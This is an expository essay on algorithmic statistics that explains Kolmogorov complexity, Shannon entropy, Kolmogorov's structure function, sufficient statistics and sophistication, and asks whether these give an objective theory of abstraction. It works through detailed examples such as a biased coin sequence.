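# Algorithmic sufficient statistics and Kolmogorov structure functions as theories of abstraction

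## Two ways to measure information and the question of objective abstraction

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some facts about an object and drops the rest. A road map, for example, keeps the junctions and drops the hedges. Sometimes the object seems to determine which facts to keep, so that any observer would have to arrive at the same summary, but at other times the choice is clearly the observer's. Two mathematical theories bear on how to tell these cases apart.

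Algorithmic statistics, which grew out of talks Andrei Kolmogorov gave in the 1970s, studies a single object and identifies its structure with the simplest model that leaves only noise unexplained. The theory of natural latents, set out in *Natural Latents* (2025), instead starts from a world of several parts. It identifies an abstraction with what the parts share, such as the temperature common to separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium.

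There are intuitive reasons to think that the meaningful part of an object depends on the observer, and also that it depends on the object itself. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, give the example of a painting, where the relevant part can be the picture, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest. A puzzle in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* supports the second view. A customer in a foreign country points at another patron's drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points at a drawing on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners who predict by weighing all computer programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. They have no common word for the drink, and the glass on the table belongs to endlessly many possible categories, yet they seem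 to have settled on the same one. Gács and colleagues want a rigorous condition that forces a sensible division of information into a meaningful part and a meaningless part. Any such condition needs a measure of information, and two are in use.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a binary string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine (one that can simulate any other) output x and halt. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. The definition also applies to text, images and recordings, since they can all be encoded in bits.

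Regular strings have short programs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones in about 55 bits, which hold the number of ones in binary and the pattern to repeat. The first n binary digits of π look patternless, but one fixed program prints them for any n, so their complexity is only about log n, the number of bits needed to write n (all logarithms here have base 2). The standard definition also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends. Encoding n therefore takes slightly more bits, log n + 2 log log n + 1.

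Most strings cannot be compressed like this. Fewer than 2ᵐ programs are shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2ᵐ strings have complexity below m. With m = n − k, this means that fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᵏ has complexity below n − k. Among million-bit strings, for example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A program can always contain its output in full, so K(x) is below n plus a term of order log n. A string whose complexity is close to its length is incompressible, and in this theory an individual string is random if it is incompressible. Fair coin flips produce such strings with overwhelming probability.

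The definition depends on the observer's choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much that choice matters. For any two universal programming languages, there is a constant C such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every string x, however long, where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities measured in the two languages. For example, if a Java program prints x, then a Java interpreter written in LISP, followed by that program, prints x in LISP. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same amount for every x, and the same argument works in the other direction. Based on this theorem, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, call the complexity of an object "an intrinsic property" of it.

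The constant still calls for some caution. For any string s, however messy, we can design a language in which the one-bit program 0 prints s, and 1 followed by an ordinary program does whatever that program did before. This language is universal, the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit, and s now has complexity 1. The theorem still holds because the constant between the old language and the new one is at least K(s) − 1. Two observers with different languages therefore agree about long strings and about how complexity grows, but they may disagree badly about one short string. Grünwald and Vitányi accept this. They describe the theory as inherently asymptotic and regard a bare statement of the form K(a) = b as not very meaningful.

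A second drawback is that no program computes K. If one did, a short program could go through the numbers in order and print the first with complexity at least m. Such a program needs a fixed number of bits c for its instructions and about 2 log m bits for m. If m is one million, the second part takes about 40 bits, so a program of c + 40 bits would print a number that by construction has no program shorter than a million bits. Whatever c is, this is a contradiction for large enough m. The proof adapts the old paradox about the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words describes.

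One can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program may still be running. In practice, a compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound that is fairly good for many kinds of data.

### Information that two strings share

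Suppose a program may read a string y at no cost. The smallest number of bits such a program needs to print x is called the conditional complexity, K(x|y). If y is a copy of x, this is a constant; if y has nothing to do with x, it is about K(x). The joint complexity K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. A chain rule connects them:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to logarithmic terms.

One half of the rule is easy to prove, because a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y will print the pair. The other half, that no description of the pair is substantially shorter, is much harder, and Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved it first. The logarithmic error arises because K(x) cannot be computed from x. If the machine receives K(x) along with x, the rule holds up to a constant, as Péter Gács showed in 1974, and K(x) takes only about log n bits to write.

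Most of the literature ignores terms of order log n, which is about 20 for a million-bit string. Gács and colleagues object that very regular data, the kind whose meaning one wants to assess, may have a total complexity not far above log n, so the ignored terms can outweigh everything else.

From the chain rule comes a measure of what two strings have in common. Their algorithmic mutual information is

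I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

the number of bits one saves by describing them together. Let x and y be strings of 1,000 bits that agree in their first half, and let the common half and the two remaining halves all be independent coin tosses. Each string has a complexity of about 1,000, the pair has about 1,500, and the mutual information is about 500, all of it in the common half. No probability distribution enters the calculation; it concerns these two strings.

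Kolmogorov thought this quantity more fundamental than the complexity of a single object. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, he observes that a map gives a good deal of information about a region of the earth, whereas the microstructure of its paper and ink has no relation to the microstructure of the ground. The map and the region are both enormously complex, but they share comparatively little information. A computation on x can increase the information x contains about y by at most roughly the length of the program, so within that margin a summary of an object contains no more information about the rest of the world than the object did.

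Information about the halting problem has a special role in algorithmic statistics. The problem is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. The halting sequence is the infinite string whose i-th bit is 1 if the i-th program halts and 0 if it does not. Epstein (2019), in *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, defines the halting information of a string x as K(x) minus the complexity of x given the halting sequence, which is the number of bits by which that sequence shortens the description of x. It is close to zero for ordinary coin tosses. The number of strings whose complexity is at most m is an extreme case. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, prove that this number, about m bits long in binary, is incompressible. Yet a program with access to the halting sequence could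 compute it from m alone, so nearly all of its bits are halting information. A randomised program is unlikely to produce such a string, because the probability that it outputs a string with at least d bits of information about any one fixed sequence is at most of the order of 2⁻ᵈ.

### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon's theory, published in 1948 and so older than Kolmogorov's, attaches information to a probability distribution. If a random variable X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

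H(X) = Σ P(x) log 1/P(x).

Shannon's coding theorem shows that the best code for the outcomes of X, with short codewords for frequent outcomes and long ones for rare outcomes, uses on average at least H(X) bits and at most one bit more. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has about 0.81 bits.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what they are. A source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is an encyclopaedia. If all strings of n bits are equally likely, an optimal code uses n bits for the string of n zeros, as it does for any other, although a program of about log n bits could print it. Entropy also requires a probability distribution, which nobody has for a novel. Kolmogorov, again quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, objected that the probabilistic definition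 suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams but gives no clear way to estimate the information in a novel.

Shannon's mutual information has the same form as algorithmic mutual information, with entropies in place of complexities: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). It is the average number of bits that knowing Y saves in reporting X, and it equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

On average, and for simple distributions, the two theories agree. If a program can compute the distribution P, then the expected complexity of its outcomes satisfies

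0 ≤ Σ P(x)K(x) − H(X) ≤ K(P) + O(1),

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P and O(1) stands for a constant. The lower bound holds because shortest programs form a code, and no code beats the entropy on average. For the upper bound, one can always describe x by first describing P and then giving the word for x in the optimal code for P, which costs about log 1/P(x) bits. Consider a million tosses of the coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Their entropy is about 811,000 bits. The distribution costs some thirty bits for the number of tosses and a constant for the rest, so the average complexity of the outcomes exceeds the entropy by a negligible amount.

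The term K(P) cannot be ignored, however. A distribution that puts all its probability on one complicated string has zero entropy, but the expected complexity of its outcome equals that string's complexity. The inequality still holds because any program for the distribution must contain the string. The agreement between entropy and expected complexity therefore fails when the distribution is as complicated as the data, and it never applied to each single outcome.

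Mutual information behaves in the same way, with the average of I(x:y) lying between I(X;Y) − K(P) and I(X;Y) + 2K(P), up to constants. More generally, Grünwald and Vitányi report that every linear inequality that holds for entropies also holds for Kolmogorov complexities up to logarithmic terms, and vice versa. Many results about random variables therefore have counterparts for individual strings.

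### Sufficient statistics, with and without a family of distributions

Statisticians had an exact notion of a lossless summary well before either theory of information. They start from a family of distributions, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. A statistic is any function S of the data, such as a mean or a count. It is sufficient for the family if the distribution of the data x given S(x) does not depend on θ. Ronald Fisher, who introduced the criterion, wanted a statistic to "summarise the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample".

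In the textbook example, a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and we toss it n times. A particular sequence with s heads has probability θˢ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, which depends on the sequence only through s. If four tosses give two heads, each of the six possible sequences has conditional probability 1/6, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. Once we know the number of heads, the order of the tosses gives no further information about θ, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. An example of a statistic that isn't sufficient is the number of heads immediately followed by another head.

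Gács and colleagues define sufficiency in Shannon's terms. A statistic S is sufficient when I(Θ;D) = I(Θ;S(D)) for every distribution over the parameter, where Θ is the parameter as a random variable and D is the data. This means that S(D) keeps all the information the data contain about the parameter. A sufficient statistic can still be longer than necessary. For example, the number of heads in the first half of the tosses and the number in the second half are together sufficient, but so is the total alone. Statisticians call a sufficient statistic minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, and the total number of heads is minimal in this sense.

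Once the family of distributions is fixed, what to keep from the data is an objective matter. Two statisticians who assume independent tosses with a fixed bias must both keep the number of heads, and both may forget the order. A third might suspect that the chance of heads depends on the previous toss. In that larger family, the sequences heads-heads-tails-tails and heads-tails-heads-tails can have different probabilities, so the number of heads is no longer sufficient, and the third statistician has to record how often each result followed each possible previous result. The same tosses therefore require different summaries depending on the family, and the data don't determine which family to use.

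The algorithmic notion of a sufficient statistic relates one string to one model, without using the family or any distribution over models. The model may be any finite set of strings that contains the data and that a program can list. The simplest such statistic, called the minimal sufficient statistic, is the theory's candidate for the structure in the string. Vereshchagin and Shen say the notion fits a situation in which an experiment has produced a string, we know nothing about the device behind it, and we cannot run the experiment again. They concede that investigators are seldom in this situation, since people usually know something about the source of their data and can often collect more.

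## Structure as the simplest model that leaves only noise

In two talks, at an information theory conference in Tallinn in 1973 and at the Moscow Mathematical Society on 16 April 1974, Kolmogorov explained how to divide the information in a single string into structure and noise. He never published a paper on the idea. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) collects what survives, chiefly a photograph of the Tallinn talk with a definition on the blackboard and a short printed abstract of the Moscow talk. Later accounts of the Tallinn talk disagree. In 1985 the information theorist Thomas Cover described the function on the blackboard, but according to a later survey, Kolmogorov proposed a related function that measures how far the data are from typical. He gave a further definition at a Moscow seminar in 1981, but apparently none of the participants knew of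 the earlier talks, so nobody asked him how the definitions were related.

The Moscow abstract distinguishes two kinds of randomness. An object is random in a "negative" sense if it has no simple definition. It is "positively probabilistically random" only if it is also an ordinary member of some simply defined set. A long run of fair coin tosses is random in both senses, since it has no simple definition and is an ordinary member of the set of all strings of its length. According to Vitányi's *Meaningful Information*, Kolmogorov questioned whether objects that are random only in the negative sense can occur in nature.

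### The structure function and the sufficiency line

A two-part description of a string x first specifies a finite set S that contains x, which is the model, and then gives the position of x in a list of the members of S, say in dictionary order. The complexity of the set, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints all its members and halts. The position takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Together the two parts amount to a program for x, so up to a constant they cannot be shorter than the shortest one:

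K(x) ≤ K(S) + log |S| + O(1).

A simple model tends to be a large set, which makes the position expensive. Kolmogorov's structure function records this trade-off. For each complexity budget k, it gives the log-size of the smallest model of x that fits the budget:

hₓ(k) = min { log |S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ k }.

The graph of this function for a string x of n bits has the budget on the horizontal axis and the log-size on the vertical axis. It starts near height n at the left edge, because a very small budget is enough to describe the set of all n-bit strings. It never rises, and it reaches zero at the latest when the budget is about K(x), which is enough to describe the set {x}. The sufficiency line is the diagonal from height K(x) on the vertical axis down to K(x) on the horizontal axis, along which model complexity and log-size add up to exactly K(x). By the inequality above, the graph cannot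 pass below this line by more than a constant. Where the graph touches the line, the two-part description is as short as any description of x can be.

A model on the sufficiency line is an algorithmic sufficient statistic. The simplest such model, found where the graph first touches the line, is the minimal sufficient statistic. According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, the gap between the graph and the line to the left of that point measures how far the best model within the complexity limit falls short of sufficiency. To the right, the graph follows the line downwards, and each extra bit in the model describes noise and shortens the description of x's position by one bit. The paper therefore counts the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic as the amount of meaningful information in x, and its log-size as the amount of noise.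 In a table of planetary observations, for example, the model would hold the law of gravity and the planets' parameters, and the noise would be the measurement errors.

A sufficient model leaves only noise. Suppose someone who knows S could describe x in a hundred bits fewer than its position in S takes. A program for S followed by this description would then print x and be about a hundred bits shorter than K(x), which is impossible. So x has no simple property that sets it apart from most other members of S. *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions* (Vitányi, 2003) gives the example of sending a picture of rain over a narrow channel. The sender can say that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. A sufficient model also contains no information that wasn't already in the data, because a program for S followed by x's position describes both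 x and S in about K(x) bits.

### Ten thousand tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads one time in three, and 10,000 tosses give 3,333 heads. We record the tosses as a string, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Every model below has to include the string's length, so we can ignore the bits that encode it.

The set of all strings of this length then takes no more bits to describe, but the position of our string within it takes 10,000. A better model is the set of strings with exactly 3,333 ones. Specifying that count takes about 13 bits, because it is a number between 0 and 10,000. The set has about 2⁹¹⁷⁶ members, so the position takes 9,176 bits. The total is 9,189 bits, which is 811 fewer than before. Most sequences with this count can't be compressed further, for the same reason that most strings are incompressible. If ours is an ordinary one, its complexity is about 9,189 bits,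 its structure is the number of ones, and their order is noise. The graph then drops from 10,000 to 9,176 within the first 13 bits allowed for the model, meets the sufficiency line there, and follows it down to zero.

The 13-bit figure is less reliable than the 811-bit saving. It is about log n, the size of the error that most theorems in this field allow, and a rough count would do nearly as well as the exact one. A probability distribution P can also replace the set. The position is then replaced by a code of log 1/P(x) bits, which comes to 9,183 bits for a coin with bias one third. Semenov and colleagues note that any computable distribution can be turned into a finite set with only a logarithmic increase in bits, which is why most of the literature uses sets.

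Fisher's criterion gives this same summary for every sequence of independent tosses, whereas the algorithmic definition applies to each sequence separately. Gács and colleagues consider the alternating string 1010…10. A 10,000-bit string of this form has 5,000 ones, and the set of all strings with that count has a log-size of about 9,993 bits. Yet a program of a few bits can print the string once the length is known, so this model is nearly 10,000 bits above the sufficiency line. The two notions still agree for typical data. Gács and colleagues prove that a statistic is sufficient in the probabilistic sense exactly when, with high probability, it is sufficient in an algorithmic sense that also takes the parameter as given.

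Other strings of 10,000 bits have quite different graphs:

- For a string of zeros, the set {x} costs only a few bits, so the graph falls to zero almost at once.
- For an incompressible string, no model improves on the set of all strings. The graph starts at 10,000, already on the sufficiency line, and follows the line all the way down.
- For 5,000 incompressible bits followed by 5,000 zeros, a good model is the set of all strings that end in 5,000 zeros. It costs a few bits and has a log-size of 5,000, so the graph falls to half its height at once and then follows the line.

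The complexities of these strings are roughly 0, 10,000 and 5,000 bits, but each has a minimal sufficient statistic of only a few bits. A string can therefore be highly complex or highly compressible without having much structure.

The minimal model need not be the one that generated the data. In Vitányi's example, y is a random string, and x is a random member of the set of strings that have a 0 wherever y has a 0. If y has 10,000 bits, about 5,000 of them are ones, and x has about 2,500 ones. Although x is a typical member of this set, specifying the set means specifying y, which takes 10,000 bits, and giving the position of x in the set takes another 5,000. Describing x by its number of ones and its position among the strings with that many ones takes only about 8,100 bits. Someone who sees only x cannot recover y, so the minimal sufficient statistic describes a biased coin, which is the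 structure that x itself supports.

### Why the model must be the simplest

The set {x} is always a sufficient statistic for x. Its complexity is K(x), up to a constant, and locating x within it takes no bits, so the two parts add up to K(x). Sufficiency alone therefore does not separate structure from noise, because {x} treats all the information in the string as structure. For the coin, it would record the result of each toss and count all 9,189 bits as structure.

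Many other sufficient models lie between the minimal one and {x}. To construct one, we list the members of a sufficient model in dictionary order, cut the list into 2ˢ equal blocks, and take the block that contains x as the new model. Specifying the block adds s bits to the model's description, plus about log s bits to mark where the block's number ends. The block is smaller than the old set by a factor of 2ˢ, so specifying x's position takes s fewer bits. With s = 100, the description of our coin sequence changes from 13 + 9,176 bits to about 113 + 9,076. In effect, the new model contains the count and also roughly the first 109 tosses. The total has hardly changed, so the new model is still sufficient up to a logarithmic term, and repeating the step eventually leads to {x}. The same construction works for models that are not sufficient, so the structure function falls by at least about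 one bit for each bit added to the budget.

Information cannot always be moved from the model into the position without lengthening the whole description. Dropping the count from the coin model saves 13 bits, but the model becomes the set of all strings and the position grows by 824 bits. Vereshchagin and Shen conclude that among models with the same total length we should prefer the largest set, because it can be converted into the smaller ones but not always the other way round. Preferring the minimal model is therefore more than a matter of taste, because a bit that can move into the position without lengthening the whole description was describing noise.

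Because K(x) is not computable, nobody can prove that a model of a long, irregular string is sufficient, though the claim can be refuted. Semenov and colleagues compare this with Karl Popper's account of science, since we may treat a sequence as fair coin tosses only until someone finds a much shorter description of it.

The definition also answers the puzzle about the painting, where the relevant part seemed to depend on the viewer. It removes the viewer's choice, but only by treating every compressible regularity as structure. A survey that Semenov and colleagues quote suggests that the minimal model of the Mona Lisa would describe it "up to brush strokes". This is right only if the strokes have no pattern once the image is known. If the painter had brushwork habits that help shorten the description, those habits belong to the minimal model too, whether or not any viewer cares about them.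 Vitányi gives the viewer more choice. An expert who wants to attribute a painting may look for separate statistics of the image, the colours and the brushwork. However, a statistic that captures only the image can be sufficient only if the colours are typical, with no further regularity of their own.

### Sophistication and effective complexity

In 1988 Moshe Koppel, who knew of Cover's account, gave a similar definition under the name sophistication. Koppel wanted to measure "the minimal amount of planning which must have gone into the generation" of a string. In this version the model is a program P that halts on every input, and the noise is the particular input D on which P prints x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest P for which the two parts come close to the best possible total:

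soph_c(x) = min { |P| : P(D) = x for some D, and |P| + |D| ≤ K(x) + c }.

Here c is a slack chosen in advance. All the outputs of P on inputs of length |D| form a finite set that contains x and has log-size at most |D|. This set gives back Kolmogorov's version.

Vitányi develops the same idea with total computable functions, which are functions that some program can compute for every input. The sophistication of x is then the complexity of the simplest such function that is sufficient for x. Vitányi proves that the number of meaningful bits in a string, which measures its structure, is the same up to a logarithmic term whether the models are finite sets, computable probability distributions or total computable functions.

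They must also agree on the slack, which is harder to settle and cannot in general be a constant. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) points out that a two-part description implicitly contains the lengths of both parts, whereas the shortest program contains only its own length, so few descriptions reach the sufficiency line exactly. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that a small change in the slack c can drastically change a string's sophistication.

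The worst case is a string for which no simple model leaves only noise. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that such non-stochastic strings exist. One might have 10,000 bits and a complexity of 9,000, with every model much simpler than the string giving a two-part description of about 10,000 bits. With a slack of 900 bits, the only acceptable models are about as complex as the string, so its sophistication is about 9,000. With a slack of 1,100, the set of all 10,000-bit strings becomes acceptable and the sophistication falls almost to zero. The coin sequence is less sensitive to the slack, because its sophistication stays at about 13 bits until the slack reaches 811.

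One remedy is coarse sophistication, which avoids choosing a slack by adding it to the length of the model as a penalty and taking the smallest sum. For the non-stochastic string this gives about 1,000. According to *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), the result stays the same up to a logarithmic term if we require only that the data be typical of the model, not that the two-part description be short. This fits a more general theorem that the best two-part models are also the models of best fit. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* objects that the measure fails for the most sophisticated strings of a given length. If a string of n bits has complexity n − δ for some small δ, then the set of all n-bit strings limits its coarse sophistication to about δ, even if no simple model captures what is special about it. The penalty makes the number stable by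 treating a small unexplained regularity as unimportant, and a different penalty would change which regularities count as small.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a closely related measure, effective complexity. It is the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities, which they represent by a probability distribution, or ensemble, of which the object is a typical member. Vitányi places effective complexity among the informal statements of the problem that the theory of sophistication makes precise. Gell-Mann and Lloyd let the observer judge which regularities are important enough for the ensemble to reproduce, while a sufficient statistic has to include every regularity that shortens the description appreciably.

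### Why the model must be a complete list

Kolmogorov's version requires a program that prints the whole set and then stops, and the later versions require a program that halts on every input. Relaxing these requirements makes the definitions trivial.

Suppose we accept, as a description of a set, a program that prints the set's members but never signals that the list is complete. For a string x of complexity k, consider the set of all strings of complexity at most k. A program given only k can enumerate this set by running all programs of up to k bits in parallel and printing their outputs. Given x's position in the order of appearance, we can recover x by running the enumeration until it reaches that position. Gács and colleagues calculate that the set has a log-size of k − K(k) and that specifying k takes K(k) bits. The sum is k, so the model lies on the sufficiency line.

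This works for every string. For our coin sequence, the model would be the set of all strings of complexity at most 9,189, which contains no information about the proportion of heads. Every other string of the same complexity would have the same minimal model, whether or not it had an interesting pattern. The first n digits of π, whose complexity is about log n, would have the same minimal model as most strings of about log n bits. Gács and colleagues observe that the only structure left in the data would be their Kolmogorov complexity.

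A complete list of the same set takes far more bits to describe. Given the list, a short program can find the first string not on it, which by construction has complexity greater than k. The list must therefore contain about k bits of information itself. Adding the position in the list brings the total to nearly 2k bits, about twice the length of the shortest description, so the trivial model is no longer sufficient.

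Koppel's version has the same problem if it allows programs that may fail to halt. The universal machine is such a program, and its length is a constant, so it can serve as the model for every string, with the real model and the noise both placed in its input. The total length stays the same up to a constant, but the sophistication of every string drops to a constant.

Vitányi considers whether the amount of structure is objective or depends on which kinds of model we allow. It is the same, up to logarithmic terms, for finite sets, distributions and total functions. It falls towards zero only when we allow arbitrary programs, because that class includes a universal model that can imitate all the others. The boundary is therefore sharp, although the only argument for stopping at total functions is that the definition would otherwise be empty. Requiring a complete list excludes the trivial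 model, but it does not keep halting information out of the minimal models of every string.

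## What the structure function theorems prove

So far, this report has called a model good if it makes the two-part description of the data short. A statistician would instead ask that the data look like a typical outcome of the model. Kolmogorov proposed definitions of both kinds, and the main theorems of algorithmic statistics show that they agree for every string and at every level of model complexity. These theorems are the best argument for the view that a single string determines its own structure.

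### Typical data and short descriptions

Let A be a finite set that contains the string x. The randomness deficiency of x in A measures how far x falls short of being a typical member:

d(x|A) = log |A| − K(x|A).

The deficiency of a string x in a set A is the number of bits that someone with the full list of A's members can save by using the shortest description of x instead of its position in the list. If x is typical, its deficiency is about zero. At most one member in 2ᶜ has a deficiency above c. A string of 10,000 zeros has a deficiency of nearly 10,000 in the set of all strings of its length, because someone who knows the length can describe the string in a few bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that a string with a small deficiency in A has every simple property that nearly all members of A have.

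The optimality deficiency measures length instead. It is the number of bits by which the two-part description exceeds the shortest description of x:

δ(x,A) = K(A) + log |A| − K(x).

It is zero, up to the error one allows, exactly when A lies on the sufficiency line. The randomness deficiency is never larger than the optimality deficiency by more than a constant, because a description of A followed by a description of x given A is itself a description of x. The chain rule gives the size of the gap:

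δ(x,A) − d(x|A) = K(A) + K(x|A) − K(x) = K(A|x), up to O(log n),

where n is the length of x. The gap is therefore the amount of information in the model that the data do not determine.

The gap can be very large. In an example from Vereshchagin and Shen, x is an incompressible string of, say, 10,000 bits, and the model is the set of all strings of that length. Both deficiencies are close to zero. If we remove another incompressible string y, unrelated to x, the set loses only one of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, so x is still typical and its randomness deficiency stays near zero. But a description of the new set also identifies y, so it must be about 10,000 bits long. The two-part description of x therefore grows to about 20,000 bits, and the optimality deficiency rises to about 10,000 bits.

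Typicality alone therefore cannot exclude a model full of irrelevant facts. Gács and colleagues show that, up to constants, a model is sufficient exactly when x is typical in it and a short program can compute the model from the shortest program for x.

### The shortest description also fits best

Suppose we may only use models of complexity at most α. We could choose the model that minimises the length of the two-part description, or the one that minimises the randomness deficiency. If α is large enough to allow a sufficient model, minimising the description length also minimises the randomness deficiency, because an optimality deficiency of zero implies a randomness deficiency of zero. For smaller α, every model misses some regularity in the data, and there is no obvious reason why the model with the shortest two-part description should miss the least.

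Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that it does. Write βₓ(α) for the smallest randomness deficiency that any model within the budget achieves, and hₓ(α) for the structure function. Then

βₓ(α) = hₓ(α) + α − K(x),

with an error of O(log n) in both the value and the budget. The right-hand side is the height of the graph above the sufficiency line, so this height measures how well the best model at each budget can fit. Moreover, any model that minimises the two-part length at a given budget has a randomness deficiency within O(log n) of the minimum.

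The non-stochastic string discussed earlier has 10,000 bits and complexity 9,000, and every much simpler model gives it a two-part description of about 10,000 bits. By the theorem, every such model also leaves about 1,000 bits of regularity unexplained, so choosing a model for its fit instead of its length would not help. The error in the budget matters where the graph is steep, because a few more bits for the model can turn a poor fit into a perfect one there.

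Vereshchagin and Vitányi stress that the result holds with certainty. Classical statistics proves that a method works with high probability over the data a source might produce, so the method could still fail on the data actually observed. The equation above holds for each individual string, even if the true source is not among the models or the data have no random source at all.

The converse does not hold in general, because a model such as the set with one string removed can fit perfectly without giving a short description. It holds at what the paper calls critical budgets, where the graph falls by more than one bit for each extra bit of model. If a model has about that complexity and fits as well as possible, it also gives a two-part description of nearly minimal length.

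The theorem also depends on using the full log |A| bits to specify x within A. Replacing log |A| with K(x|A), the length of the shortest program that picks x out of the set, can make a poor model score as well as a good one. For example, take a string of n zeros and two probability models, a fair coin and a coin that always gives zeros. If we know n, a program of constant length prints the string under either model, so the compressed totals are equal up to a constant. With the standard code of log 1/P(x) bits, the string takes n bits under the fair coin and zero under the other.

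The same curve appears in two settings that do not involve typical members of sets, the first of which is prediction. A predictor reads x bit by bit, assigns probabilities to the possible values of each next bit, and loses log 1/p bits if it gave the actual bit probability p. We can turn a model A into a predictor by taking the members of A that begin with the bits read so far and using the fraction that continue with a 1 as the probability of a 1. Its total loss on x is exactly log |A|. Conversely, a predictor's probabilities for all n-bit strings add up to 1, so its total loss can be m bits or less on at most 2ᵐ of them, and these strings form a model. The smallest loss that a predictor of complexity α can achieve on x is therefore hₓ(α), with an error of O(log n) in both the loss and α.

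The other setting is computing time. Let B(k) be the largest number of complexity at most k, which grows faster than any computable function of k. Requiring programs for x to finish within B(k) steps can make the shortest one longer. As a function of k, this extra length follows the same curve as the two deficiencies, again up to O(log n). Semenov and colleagues call the agreement of all three the main theorem of algorithmic statistics.

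### Why many models imply a simpler one

The hard part of proving the best-fit theorem is replacing a model that fits well but contains irrelevant information with one of lower complexity that fits about as well. Let A be a model of x with complexity i and log-size j, and let k = K(A|x) be the number of bits of information in A that x does not determine.

The string x must then have about 2ᵏ models within the same limits. Given x, i and j, a program can list these models, and we can specify A by its position in the list. If the list were much shorter than 2ᵏ, writing that position would take fewer than k bits, but we assumed that no description of A given x is that short.

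It remains to show that a string x with 2ᵏ models of complexity i and log-size j also has a model of the same log-size and complexity only i − k. Vereshchagin and Shen prove this by counting. They run all programs of up to i bits in parallel and collect every set of log-size at most j that the programs print. There are about 2ⁱ such sets, with at most 2ⁱ⁺ʲ members in total, counting repetitions. A string is called rich if at least 2ᵏ of the sets contain it, so there are at most 2ⁱ⁺ʲ⁻ᵏ rich strings, including x. They then divide the rich strings, in order of appearance, into portions of 2ʲ strings. The portion that contains x is the simpler model, because there are only about 2ⁱ⁻ᵏ portions and so its number takes only i − k bits.

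This argument has a gap, because the portion that contains x might never fill up, and no program can determine in general when to stop waiting and print the list. The procedure avoids this problem by working in batches. When a new rich string appears, it outputs every string that at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ sets already contain, and it closes the current portion even if it is not full. This at most doubles the number of strings. After such a batch, no new rich string can appear until another 2ᵏ⁻¹ sets have arrived, so there are only about 2ⁱ⁻ᵏ batches and equally few unfilled portions. The number of a portion still takes about i − k bits, with an error of O(log n).

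The set with one string removed illustrates the argument. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose the missing string, and nearly all of the resulting sets are models of x whose complexity and log-size are both about 10,000. So there must be a model with the same log-size and almost no complexity, and the set of all 10,000-bit strings is one.

In general, the new model has the same log-size as A but is simpler by K(A|x) bits, so its optimality deficiency is no larger than the randomness deficiency of A, up to O(log n). Applying this to the best-fitting model at a given budget proves the theorem. The argument builds the new model from scratch, so it does not work if models must have a prescribed form. That case needs a harder proof.

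### Every permitted curve occurs

Up to logarithmic terms, the structure function starts no higher than n, falls by at least one bit for each extra bit of budget, and reaches zero at K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, conversely, for every curve with these properties, some string has a structure function that follows it. The error is O(log n) plus a term proportional to the curve's complexity, which is small if the curve has only a few corners.

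To construct the string, we forbid, for each budget i, all sets of complexity at most i and log-size at most t, where t is the height of the curve at i. There are about 2ⁱ such sets, so together they contain at most about 2ⁱ⁺ᵗ strings. Since the curve falls by at least one bit per bit of budget, i + t is largest at the left edge, where it is at most n. If we lower each size limit t by a multiple of log n bits, some n-bit string lies outside all the forbidden sets. Let x be the first such string in dictionary order; it has no model noticeably below the curve.

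We still need a model of x on the curve at each budget i. A program starts with a candidate set, the first 2ᵗ strings of length n. It then lists the forbidden sets, crossing out the members of each. Whenever it has crossed out every string in the candidate set, it replaces the set with the first 2ᵗ strings not yet crossed out. The last candidate set contains x, because x is the first string the program never crosses out.

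We can specify the last candidate by the number of replacements, which is at most about 2ⁱ. Forbidden sets of complexity at most i cause at most about 2ⁱ replacements, because there are at most about 2ⁱ such sets. The remaining forbidden sets contain at most about 2ⁱ⁺ᵗ strings for each budget, and each replacement uses up 2ᵗ strings, so these sets also cause at most about 2ⁱ replacements for each budget. The number of replacements therefore takes about i bits to write, so the last candidate has the required complexity.

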